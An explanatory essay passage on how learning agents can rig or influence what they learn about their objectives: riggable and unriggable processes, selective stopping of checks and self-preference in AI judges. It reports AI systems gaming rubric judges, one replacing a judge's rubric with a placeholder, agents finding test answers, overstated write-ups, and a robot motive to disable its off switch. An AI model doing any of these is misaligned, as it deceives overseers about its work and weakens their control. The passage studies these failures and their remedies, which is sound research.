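In the second version of cake or death, the agent considers three possible worlds. In one it asks and hears "cake", in another it asks and hears "death", and in the third it doesn't ask. In the third world, the answer it foresees doesn't affect its values, because nobody gives an answer.

A commenter on *Cake, or death!* objected that a possible world should specify what would happen for each action the agent might take. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" would then already know that the programmer favours cake. It would bake a cake, for a value of 1, whether or not it asked, so it would gain nothing by not asking.

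The objection is correct about this case, and much of the later work builds on the same idea. But the designer also has to make the right objective depend on what the programmer would say rather than what they have said. Even that may not be enough, because the answer can depend on when or how the agent asks. If the programmer would say "cake" in the morning and "death" after a long day, a complete description of the world includes both answers but doesn't determine which one counts.

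### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues give a general account in their 2020 paper on learning a reward function online. A *reward-function learning process* takes a complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and assigns each reward function R a probability P(R | h) of being the right one.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η links each possible environment μ directly to reward functions, in such a way that

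P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h),

where Σ adds up over the environments. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

The definition of *unriggable* uses the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities after history h:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R.

A process is *unriggable* if, whatever has happened so far, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy the agent could follow, and *riggable* otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

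Suppose the child choosing between banking and medicine would get a reward of 10 from banking and 1 from medicine, and adopts whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. The child can then have any of these kinds of process, depending on what it believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Kind of process |
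|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

In the middle case, both parents are equally likely to say banker, so the child can't make banking more likely by choosing which parent to ask. But suppose the mother would in fact say banker and the father doctor. The child will become certain of banking if it asks her and certain of medicine if it asks him, so no fact about the family determines the right career.

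*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that such in-between processes generally become riggable if the agent can get extra information. For example, if the child overhears that its father favours medicine, asking him is now worth 1 while asking the mother still averages 5.5, so the process has become riggable.

### Doing worse by every objective

An agent with a riggable process may accept a loss that no candidate objective justifies. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 in either career. In the riggable case, the child still asks her, because banking gives 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father gives only 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by both the banking standard (10 instead of 9) and the medical standard (1 instead of 0).

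The trustees could do the same. Suppose they will adopt whichever measure the patients they interview prefer, and they know that infection patients will choose years of life and pain patients will choose years in good health. The infection programme scores 10 on years of life, and the pain programme scores 8 on years in good health. The trustees will therefore interview infection patients even if doing so lowers the score on either measure by 1, since 9 is still more than 8. If they interviewed pain patients and funded the infection programme anyway, they would score 1 point higher on both measures.

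Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an optimal agent never does it under an unriggable process. They also prove that if a process is riggable, someone could replace its reward functions with others, keeping the weighted averages between them intact, so that the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. Nothing in the structure of a riggable learning process therefore prevents this behavior, though not every riggable agent will show it with the reward functions it has.

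### Why a correct average is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues also describe an unriggable process that goes badly wrong. A coin toss decides an agent's side in a chess game. On heads it plays white and gets a reward if white wins. On tails it plays black and gets a reward unless white wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals but not the sides. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But swapping lets the agent get its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

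The agent has changed which goal goes with which side, but not how likely each goal is. Armstrong had found the same problem in 2015 with statements that mix facts and values. Suppose the cake-or-death agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It plans to make whichever is easier, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right objective is the harder one, it will make one of the right thing, worth 1. It would therefore prefer not to hear this, even though the statement leaves the probability of each objective at 50%.

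Armstrong concluded that the expected probability of each objective has to stay the same given any fact, not just overall. For every objective u, action a and fact h,

expected value of P(u is right | h, a) = P(u is right | h).

The chess agent violates this condition. If the coin lands heads, swapping moves the probability that "white wins" is the right goal from 1 to 0.

An agent can also gain by leaving its objective to chance. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes agents that randomise their preferences as a substitute for learning when learning is slow or incomplete. If the trustees flip a coin to decide whether to count life or health, and fund the matching programme, they will score 10 or 8, an average of 9. They would expect the same score if they found out for certain which measure was right. But they have learned nothing from the coin, so by their original beliefs either programme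 is still worth only 6. A test for rigging won't detect the problem, because a fair coin is equally likely to pick either measure.

The Refinement Reflection Principle has the same gap. It requires an agent's current value for an option to equal the value the agent expects to assign that option after reflection. Trustees who plan to toss the coin value the infection programme at 6 now and will value it at 10 or 2 afterwards, which averages 6, so they satisfy the principle without having learned anything.

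The Reflection Principle and unriggability both require today's estimate to equal the average of tomorrow's, but the principle applies to agents and unriggability to learning processes. London and Mohseni assume that a rational agent obeys their principle, while Armstrong and colleagues test a learning process by comparing all the policies an agent might follow under it. The child who pays to ask its mother is acting rationally given how it learns, so the fault is in the process. An agent that obeys the Reflection Principle for every method of reflection available to it can't expect to raise an option's value by picking a convenient method. London and Mohseni therefore assume away this kind of rigging, which is reasonable for proving that reflection has value but doesn't help show whether a particular agent is rigging its reflection.

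Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a large enough set of environments, for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, and so the same best behaviour. This seems to strengthen the case for unriggability, but the uninfluenceable process may need very odd reward functions. When the child's parents are independent and both would say banker, its reward function is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's. If two advisers to the charity were likewise independent and both favoured years of life, the corresponding measure would value the infection programme at 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 14 and the pain programme at 2. It would count healthy years against a programme, which no trustee wants.

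### The child in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated world of twelve squares. When the agent starts, there is money one square to its north and a stethoscope one square to its south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. The agent can ask its father, one square to the west, or its mother, two squares to the east. Each turn reduces its reward by 0.1. Until it asks a parent, the agent gives each career half weight.

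They compared this standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, whose right career is the one the mother would recommend if it went straight to her. They treated her answer as the truth for both agents and trained each agent 1,000 times by trial and error. The best policies had these values:

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's own score | Its true value | Counterfactual agent |
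|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, but the standard agent takes five turns instead of one because, under its learning rule, the banker's reward counts only after it has asked. In the second case, asking would commit the standard agent to the stethoscope, so it avoids the question and takes the money, which is worth 10 at half weight, less 0.1 for the turn. By the true standard the money is worth nothing, so the agent has only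 used up a turn.

In the third case, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the agent then picks up the wrong object, for a true value of −0.3. The agent's mistake here is to treat a convenient source as being as good as the correct one, whereas in the first two cases it was trying to get an easy career.

The true values depend on the researchers' decision to make the mother the authority. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent's behaviour in the third case would have been exactly right, and its true value in the first case would have been −0.5 instead of 9.5. The experiment shows that ordinary trial and error can find these policies when the learning rule rewards them, but a world of twelve squares provides little evidence of how often they would arise in a large AI system.

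### Conserving expected beliefs

The most direct remedy is to impose Armstrong's condition on the agent's beliefs. The condition extends a familiar property of Bayesian learning, which *Learning and manipulating learning* calls conservation of expected evidence. A person can't expect a piece of evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction, because if they did, they should have changed those beliefs already. In Everitt and Hutter's example, deciding to look in a fridge gives a person no evidence about whether it contains milk, but seeing the milk does.

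An agent that met the condition would still use resources to get information that could improve its decisions. It would have no other reason to seek information, and no reason to avoid information it could get without using resources. Armstrong considered adding a separate desire to learn, which might be useful early on, but this would bring back the incentive to avoid some information. For example, the agent might avoid a person likely to make it less sure of what it had already learned. The larger difficulty is that Armstrong didn't know how to design an agent that satisfies the condition, and thought that requiring it for every possible fact might be too strict.

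Everitt and Hutter turned the overall version of the condition into a restriction on actions that doesn't require the designer to list every way of tampering with a sensor. Their agent may choose an action only if, in every state that could result, the probability that the sensor reports a given reward equals the probability the agent assigns to that being the true reward. For example, it may not fix the sensor at 1 and lose at chess, because the sensor would be certain to report 1, while the agent gives only a one-third chance that losing is worth 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction the agent ranks its permitted actions by its original beliefs about the goal, so it tries not to lose.

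In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the restriction limited the other agent to states with working sensors.

The proof covers an agent that acts once. If the chess program thought its two goals equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass the test, and the program would learn the wrong goal. It gains nothing from this if it never acts again, but if it has more moves to make, it might gain in the same way as the chess agent that swaps its goals. The designer also needs to give the agent beliefs about rewards and objectives that agree with each other whenever the sensor works properly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this in general.

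### Learning what would have happened

Counterfactual learning makes the objective depend on a course of events that the agent can't change. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent whose task is to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write and put in an envelope in an hour's time. That agent can write the function itself. Doing so would be useless if its task were instead to maximise the function somebody would have written had nobody switched the agent on.

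This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy, and the right reward function in each environment is whatever the original process would have taught an agent that followed that policy. The agent can behave differently, and it can still take extra steps to learn what the default would have taught it. In the third gridworld case, the counterfactual agent walked to the mother for an expected reward of 5.0, when it could have taken the money at once for an expected 4.9.

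The trustees could do something similar by drawing the names of a hundred patients before any interviews and agreeing to count only those patients' answers. They would then gain nothing by talking to more convenient patients. They might still influence the chosen patients through the wording of the questions, so they would have to fix that in advance too.

The main weakness is that the result is only as good as the default. If the default is to ask a parent who gives poor advice, the agent will pursue a poor objective. The designer must also define the default precisely enough for the agent to reason about it, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", a problem Armstrong and colleagues leave aside. The agent may also struggle to work out what would have happened under the default, especially once its actions have made the world very different.

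### Paying the agent for changing its mind

*Indifference* removes the agent's incentive to avoid or steer what it learns by compensating it for any change of objective. *Proper value learning through indifference* gives the example of a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and values a gift to Oxfam a tenth as much. If someone else gives £9 a day to the malaria charity, the donor can switch to Oxfam and lose nothing by their own values, since £9 plus a tenth of £10 is £10.

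A designer can pay an artificial agent in utility instead of money. When its objective changes from u to v, the agent goes on to maximise

v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change),

where E(v | change) is how well it expects to do by v if the change happens, and E(u | no change) is how well it would have expected to do by u otherwise. In the second version of cake or death, the agent expects 1 if it asks and 1.5 if it doesn't. If it asks, the formula subtracts 1 and adds 1.5, so it expects 1.5 either way and has no reason to stay silent. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues u fully until the change and v fully after it, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change.

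Compensation also removes an agent's good reasons to refine its measure. In the first version of cake or death, asking is worth 2 and silence 1.5, so the agent has a good reason to ask. Compensation makes both worth 1.5, so the agent won't ask if asking takes any effort. Armstrong acknowledges that the method produces only indifference, and that a designer who wants the agent to learn must add a motive for it.

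The agent will also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain under its present objective. It has no particular reason to preserve the machinery that updates its values, and might build helpers without that machinery. Commenters on *Proper value learning through indifference* worried that the agent wouldn't resist a saboteur. The reply was that the designer specifies which changes the agent is compensated for, such as those that follow a conversation with certain people, and the agent will resist any others. But someone who gets control of the approved route can change the agent's objective without the agent resisting.

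Another commenter questioned whether this machinery was necessary. An agent could treat people's values as existing facts that cause what they say, and update its beliefs in the usual way. If it threatened someone into saying "death", it would know that the threat explained the answer, and so would learn nothing about their values. This is a much more natural design, and it makes the learning uninfluenceable as long as those values really are fixed. Both sides of the discussion recognised that the hard part is building a good enough model of how people's words relate to what they want.

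### What counts as learning?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point about *assistance games*, in which a machine helps a person whose reward function it doesn't know. Each game has a fixed reward function from the start, so a machine that plays optimally can't be rigging what it learns, relative to the beliefs the game gave it. The reply was that a process can look like ordinary learning and still be riggable, for example "start with even odds on cake and death, and update according to what the programmer says". Shah agreed that bad starting beliefs or a bad rule for updating them could cause serious trouble, but considered this a separate problem from rigging. The exchange is in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* and the discussion below it.

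An agent can pass the formal tests and still press its programmer for an easier instruction. Suppose a designer gives an agent the single objective "make cakes if the programmer says cake, and cause deaths if the programmer says death". That objective never changes, so the agent can't influence it. The agent would still press the programmer to say "death", because deaths are easier to produce. Armstrong and colleagues accept that an agent's behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether its learning process is riggable. Their tests assess that process, not whether the objective is good.

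Designers also can't simply ban objectives that depend on what people say. A surgeon, for example, should operate only if the patient consents, and may properly try to persuade them. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* compares strawberries with heroin. Someone who dislikes strawberries might come to love them after a few tries, and someone who doesn't want heroin might ask for more after being forced to take it. Most people would accept an AI system that gently recommended the strawberries but not one that administered the heroin. But in both cases the system can foresee that the person will later approve. To tell the cases apart, it needs to know which changes of mind people consider legitimate, which is itself part of what they value.

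Designers will probably make mistakes in the learning process at first and want to correct them while the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a process at run time, "it will almost certainly be riggable", because the agent can then gain by influencing the modifications. Making a process unriggable requires designers to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. The paper suggests looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

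The incentive to rig such a process grows with the gap between the agent's best scores under different objectives. The child would give up as much as 9 points to ask its mother instead of its father, while the trustees would give up at most 2 to interview infection patients instead of pain patients. If the trustees subtracted 2 from both scores in the years-of-life column, each measure would still rank the programmes the same way, but the best score would be 8 under either, so they would no longer care which patients they interviewed. They could still raise their expected score from 5 to 8 by tossing a coin.

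## Does the effort spent on checking become biased in people and AI systems?

The trustees could get a convenient answer by choosing which patients to interview. Even if they interviewed a fair sample and recorded every answer correctly, their choice of when to stop could bias the result.

### Stopping after good news

Suppose a programme's true quality is 0. Each check gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, so a single check is right on average. An agent that hopes the programme is good stops checking if the first reading is +1, but if it is −1, the agent checks once more and reports the average of the two readings.

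Half the time, the agent reports +1. A quarter of the time it sees −1 and then +1, and reports 0. In the remaining quarter it sees −1 twice and reports −1. The average report is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = +0.25.

The agent neither falsifies nor hides any reading. The bias arises because it stops after a lucky first reading but takes a second after an unlucky one, which may cancel out the first. For example, two agents might each read +1 and stop, while a third reads −1 then +1 and a fourth reads −1 twice. Their six readings add up to 0, but if each agent reports the average of its readings, the four reports average 0.25. Someone who pooled the raw readings would therefore find no bias.

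Allowing more checks makes the bias larger. If the agent allows itself a third check whenever its average still isn't positive, the average report rises to 0.33. With no limit on checks, the agent would always reach a positive average eventually, and its reports would average about 0.57.

A Bayesian whose prior (starting probabilities) matches how often programmes are good avoids this bias on average. Suppose half of all programmes are good, each check is right 80% of the time, and, as before, the agent checks a second time only if the first reading is bad.

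| Readings | How often this happens | Probability that the programme is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 80% |
| Bad, then good | 16% | 50% |
| Bad, then bad | 34% | 6% |

The agent's final probabilities, weighted by how often they happen, average 50%, its starting probability. A Bayesian agent treats one good reading as weaker evidence than two, so stopping early doesn't raise its confidence on average. This is true of any stopping rule that depends only on the readings, because of conservation of expected evidence.

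The prior has to be correct, though. If the agent thinks half of programmes are good when only 10% are, its final probability that a programme is good averages 32% with selective stopping and 29% if it always checks twice. Both are far too high, and the stopping rule now affects the average.

### When success means passing a threshold

Even a correct prior is not enough protection when a decision depends on passing a threshold. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30% and convicts if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and by law must report the full result.

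An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions with one that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then raises the probability of guilt to 50%, where the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and convicts. The conviction rate is 60%, although the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and knows why the prosecutor chose this investigation.

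The judge's estimates of the probability of guilt still average 30%, since they are 50% in 60 cases and zero in the other 40. The prosecutor gains because the judge would have acquitted at 30% anyway, so lowering the probability to zero in those 40 cases loses no convictions. The judge gains nothing, because the verdicts after the investigation are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

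Few people can design an investigation so precisely, but choosing when to stop one has a similar effect. Suppose a trustee wants the board to fund a programme that has a 30% chance of being good. The board will fund it if that chance reaches 50%. Each check is right 80% of the time, and the board sees every result and updates correctly.

| How the trustee investigates | Chance of funding |
|---|---|
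| Finds out the truth for certain | 30% |
| Always makes three checks | 34% |
| Stops once good readings outnumber bad ones, after three checks at most | 44% |
| Does the same with no limit on checks | 47% |

With three checks every time, 79% of the programmes the board funds are good, compared with only 63% when the trustee stops as soon as good readings outnumber bad ones. The board knows this, and 63% is above its threshold.

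The trustee and the board could be the same person. Someone who wants to believe something may look for evidence only until they have enough to meet their own standard. Their refinement is then self-serving, even though they believe nothing false about the evidence. A test for riggable learning that compares only average beliefs would miss this.

### Do people check bad news more?

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In one experiment, students tested their saliva for an enzyme deficiency that supposedly raised their risk of disease later in life. They dipped a paper strip and had to seal it in an envelope once they thought the test was complete. The strip was ordinary yellow paper and never changed colour. Ditto and Lopez told some students that it would turn green if they were healthy, and others that it would turn green if they had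 the deficiency.

Both groups saw the same yellow strip, but it was bad news only for the first group. Those students waited about 30 seconds longer before deciding that the test was complete. About 52% of them rechecked the result, for example by dipping the strip again, compared with 18% of the students for whom yellow was good news. The first group also rated the test as less accurate and listed more recent events in their lives that might have distorted the result.

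Some of this could happen without any wish to be healthy. Most students would reasonably expect to be healthy, so the first group expected the strip to turn green and had a reason to wait. A surprising result also deserves more checking. Suppose 5% of students have a deficiency and a test is right 90% of the time. After a bad result, the chance of a deficiency is only 32%, so a second test could easily change the conclusion. After a good result, the chance of being healthy is above 99%, so a second test would be nearly useless.

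Another of their experiments has a similar problem. People judging which of two students was more intelligent needed less information to decide that an unpleasant student was the less intelligent one. They may have wanted to think badly of that student, or they may have believed that pleasant people tend to be more able. To isolate the motive, an experiment has to make the welcome and unwelcome results equally surprising and the two possible mistakes equally serious. Otherwise, a careful checker with no preference could behave the same way.

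### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid learning about a bad result by never checking. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang studied this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), where one participant chose payments for themselves and a stranger. In the basic version, option A gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gave each of them $5. Most choosers (74%) picked B, the fair option.

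In another version, choosers still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but they didn't know which option was better for the stranger. Either A gave the stranger $1 and B gave $5, or the reverse, with equal probability. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. When the payments matched the basic version, only 38% chose B.

Someone who would rather both people get $5 than get $6 themselves and leave a stranger $1 should want to know whether their interests conflict. If they do, the person can choose B, which gives each of them $5. If not, the person can choose A, and both do well. Without this information, the stranger gets $3 on average from either option, so a selfish person can easily defend taking the extra dollar as harmless.

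But not everyone who stayed ignorant was looking for an excuse. About a quarter of choosers took A even when they knew the payments, and the information has no value to someone who will take A regardless. Others may have been in a hurry or not thought about the button. The experiment was also small, with 32 choosers in the version with the button.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of many later experiments of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and the share of generous choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received the information. People who chose to look were about 7 points more generous than people who received the information automatically, which suggests that some of the difference between lookers and avoiders existed before they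 chose whether to look.

Vu and colleagues conclude that the results fit with people seeking excuses that protect their self-image. The drop in generosity is hard to explain if all the avoiders would have been selfish anyway, because they would have made the same choice with the information. Inattention among some of them explains the drop more easily, since an inattentive person who would have been fair if informed may also take the larger payment. The 40% is therefore better read as an upper limit on deliberate avoidance in these experiments than as an estimate of it.

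### AI systems that learn to satisfy a judge

Many tasks people give to language models, such as medical advice, have no answer key. Developers often train models on these tasks using a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question. Another language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the trained model's reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The rubric and its judge are a proxy for the quality of the answer, so training hard against them can lead to overoptimisation.

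In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a model's answers during training with two judges, the one that set its reward and a stronger one that didn't. On medical questions kept out of training, the training judge's score rose to 72%. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen to about 28% by step 600. The model was increasingly giving template-like answers that met generic criteria, such as being well organised. The stronger judge can also make mistakes, but a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose.

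Language models can also write the rubric, and they leave gaps. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the capital of France, so an answer that says Paris but puts France in Asia gets full marks. The paper's remedy is to have one model write bad answers that satisfy the current rubric while another revises the rubric to catch them. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Revising the rubric with ordinary answers, instead of ones designed to expose its failures, reached only 72.8%.

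Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes eleven ways that scores went wrong over several months of running agents that rewrote their own instructions to score better on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. In one, the system was trying to bring an AI judge's ratings of code closer to human ratings on a five-point scale. It replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, the software filled in a 3 for everything, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system kept the change, because a constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings.

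In another paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi distinguishes a system that adapts to a fixed evaluator from one whose evaluator also changes in response. In one example of the first, a rewritten set of instructions raised a judge's approval of an agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the agent was no more precise at identifying defects. Repairing the evaluator may not solve this, because a system and its evaluator often end up with shared blind spots when both keep adapting, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

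Wahi's reports come from one set of production systems, with test suites of 9 to 100 cases and mostly single runs, so they are better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen. The failures also don't depend on a model wanting a good grade. The placeholder rubric was kept because it scored well, just as a lucky proposal wins a grant.

### Do models overrate their own work?

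A model that judges its own output may favour it from the start. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models also preferred their own output to better human work.

More capable models don't seem to be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. But the size of the effect varies with the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), Garg trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories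 from their own character or model family only slightly.

Self-preference can arise without anything like vanity. If a model judges work by the same standard it used when writing, its own work will naturally fit. It may also miss a mistake for the same reason it made it.

The consequences depend on what the model uses its judgment for. Suppose a model overrates everything it writes by one point out of ten. It can still pick the best of its own drafts, because it ranks them correctly. But it will wrongly prefer its own draft worth 7 to a human's work worth 7.5. And if it keeps revising until it scores a draft at 8, it will stop when the draft is worth 7.

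### Do AI systems choose how much to check?

If an agent stops checking too soon because its judge is too generous, the fault is in the judge. But an agent with an accurate judge can still get a biased result if it checks again after bad results and stops after good ones. Most of the evidence on AI systems is about flawed judges, and very little of it is about the choice between checking again and stopping.

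In the rubric experiments, the researchers set how many times the judge scored each answer and how many rounds of revision to allow. The trained models could change their answers but not the amount of checking. The failures in these experiments would happen even if every answer got the same scrutiny.

Wahi's system treats approvals and rejections differently by design. An approved change goes ahead, but when the AI grader rejects a change, another model revises it and tries again, up to three times. If such a grader wrongly approved 20% of bad changes, and its errors were independent, a bad change would get through within three attempts 49% of the time. Wahi notes that these retries can teach the system to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. To guard against this, the system reruns the tests after applying a change and removes the change if the pass rate falls.

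Agents working on research have more freedom to decide what to check. Hong found that the models relied on their first attempts in research tasks. An earlier round of Epoch's tests, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, included an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer. As a result, 22% of runs produced no answer, and Astra presented this as a key finding about the models instead of a flaw in its own setup. In another Epoch project, agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. They achieved at most 15% of its gain, and their write-ups overstated what they had done, according to Owen and Bye (2026) in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

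All three cases involve careless reporting or too little checking. None shows that the agents would have checked more if the result had been unwelcome. Astra might have accepted a dull result from a faulty setup just as readily as an interesting one.

A direct test would resemble Ditto and Lopez's experiment. Researchers could let an agent decide how many times to check a result, and randomise whether the first reading favours the agent's own proposal or a rival one. If both readings were equally surprising and important, any difference in the number of further checks would be evidence of self-serving refinement. Measuring how often the agent reports a false result wouldn't be enough, because an agent with poor judgement could make the same errors without being biased.

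### Deciding on the checks in advance

The simplest way to prevent selective stopping is to set the number of checks in advance. In the example with readings of +1 and −1, an agent that always checks twice reports 0 on average. But setting the number in advance wastes effort when the first few readings are clear, as it did with the trustees' consultations.

An agent can avoid most of that waste by fixing the stopping rule in advance instead of the number of readings. The rule "stop when either answer leads by two" treats good and bad readings alike, so for a programme of quality 0, any run of readings that ends in a good report is as likely as the same run with good and bad swapped, which ends in a bad report. The rule "stop when the good readings lead" lacks this symmetry, even if the agent commits to it before taking any readings.

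Early commitment can make things worse by making a slanted investigation more believable. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses the investigation before knowing how it will turn out, and has to report the result. If he could hide the result or secretly start again, the judge would have less reason to believe it. A trustee who announces a plan in advance may therefore still be investigating unfairly, and the board still needs to ask who chose the plan and whether it would have served someone who hoped for the opposite answer.

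Another option is to make part of the choice at random. *Rubric Dropout* randomly removed about 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. When training used the full rubric, the stronger judge's score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were removed. This is a useful improvement given that it required no extra judging, but most of the decline remained.

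### Checking good results as hard as bad ones

Suppose the charity reviews 100 programmes, half of them good, and its reviews are right 80% of the time. It gets 50 good verdicts and 50 bad ones, with 10 mistakes in each group. It can recheck 50 programmes, and a recheck is always right.

| Which verdicts the charity rechecks | Bad programmes accepted | Good programmes rejected | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
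| All 50 bad verdicts | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Half of each group, at random | 5 | 5 | 50 |

Both policies leave 10 mistakes, so counting mistakes wouldn't distinguish them. But if the charity rechecks only bad verdicts, all its remaining mistakes will be bad programmes judged good, and it will think 60% of the programmes are good when the true figure is 50%.

Some results deserve more checking than others. A student has more reason to repeat a test when the result is surprising, and a charity might reasonably check harder before accepting a programme that could injure people. These reasons depend on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. The charity's trustees can write them down before they see the results, which makes it harder to invent reasons afterwards for rechecking results they dislike.

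Software allows more aggressive checks. Wahi's system, for example, includes test cases that no agent could pass honestly, so a perfect score is suspicious. Investigating only low scores would have missed the agents described in the same report, which found the answers to their tests and appeared to pass 100% of them when their real success rate was 68%.

### Giving the checks to someone else

A separate evaluator has less reason to favour the agent's work, but it may share the agent's weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the example of a fake 3D model that a judge could detect only by opening the project and inspecting its geometry. An AI judge that can't operate the software reliably won't make that check, for much the same reason that the AI worker couldn't do the job.

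The agent may also keep control of what the evaluator sees. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge is independent, rational and impartial, but still convicts 60% of defendants when only 30% are guilty, because the prosecutor chooses the investigation. To prevent this, someone else has to choose it. For the charity, an outside reviewer should decide which patients to interview and when to stop, as well as interpret the answers.

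Wahi's system divides these powers. One model diagnoses failures, a second proposes changes and a third grades them. Only a coordinating agent can run the tests or apply a change, and it must follow mechanical rules that override the grader's approval. This is sensible where such rules exist, as they do for software that fails to run, but it helps less with questions such as whether a year of health is worth more than a year of life. Wahi also concedes that the grader is still an unreliable language model.

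Separate checks can also confirm that an improvement is real. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents optimised for scores on chosen tests, but the best methods also did well on a test the agents hadn't optimised for, in separate audits of longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

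Good separate checks are often too expensive to use all the time. *Rubric Dropout* used its stronger judge only once every 20 steps because it was about 20 times as expensive as the training judge. Even these occasional checks would have been enough to stop the medical training near step 240, before the answers got worse. But a developer who picks the version with the best of 30 such gradings is again selecting partly for luck, and would need to grade that version afresh to know how good it is.

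## Should the agent refine its measure alone or defer to someone else?

An agent that doubts its own measure of success can leave the decision to someone else, which helps if that person judges better or knows something the agent doesn't. AI researchers have studied this choice mostly through a simple game in which a machine decides whether to let people switch it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know whether the action is good for her. Switching off is worth 0.

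Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the robot waits and the person judges correctly, she will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The advantage of deferring is therefore 0.5. In general, if U is the action's unknown value and E stands for the expected value,

advantage of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

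If the person judges correctly, the robot can expect to do at least as well by waiting for her decision as by acting or switching itself off, and better whenever the action's value, U, could be either above or below zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to Good's theorem on free information, with the person's decision as the information. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off. If the robot were certain that the action was good, waiting would gain nothing, and any chance of her stopping it by mistake would be a reason to disable the switch.

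### Checking in private first

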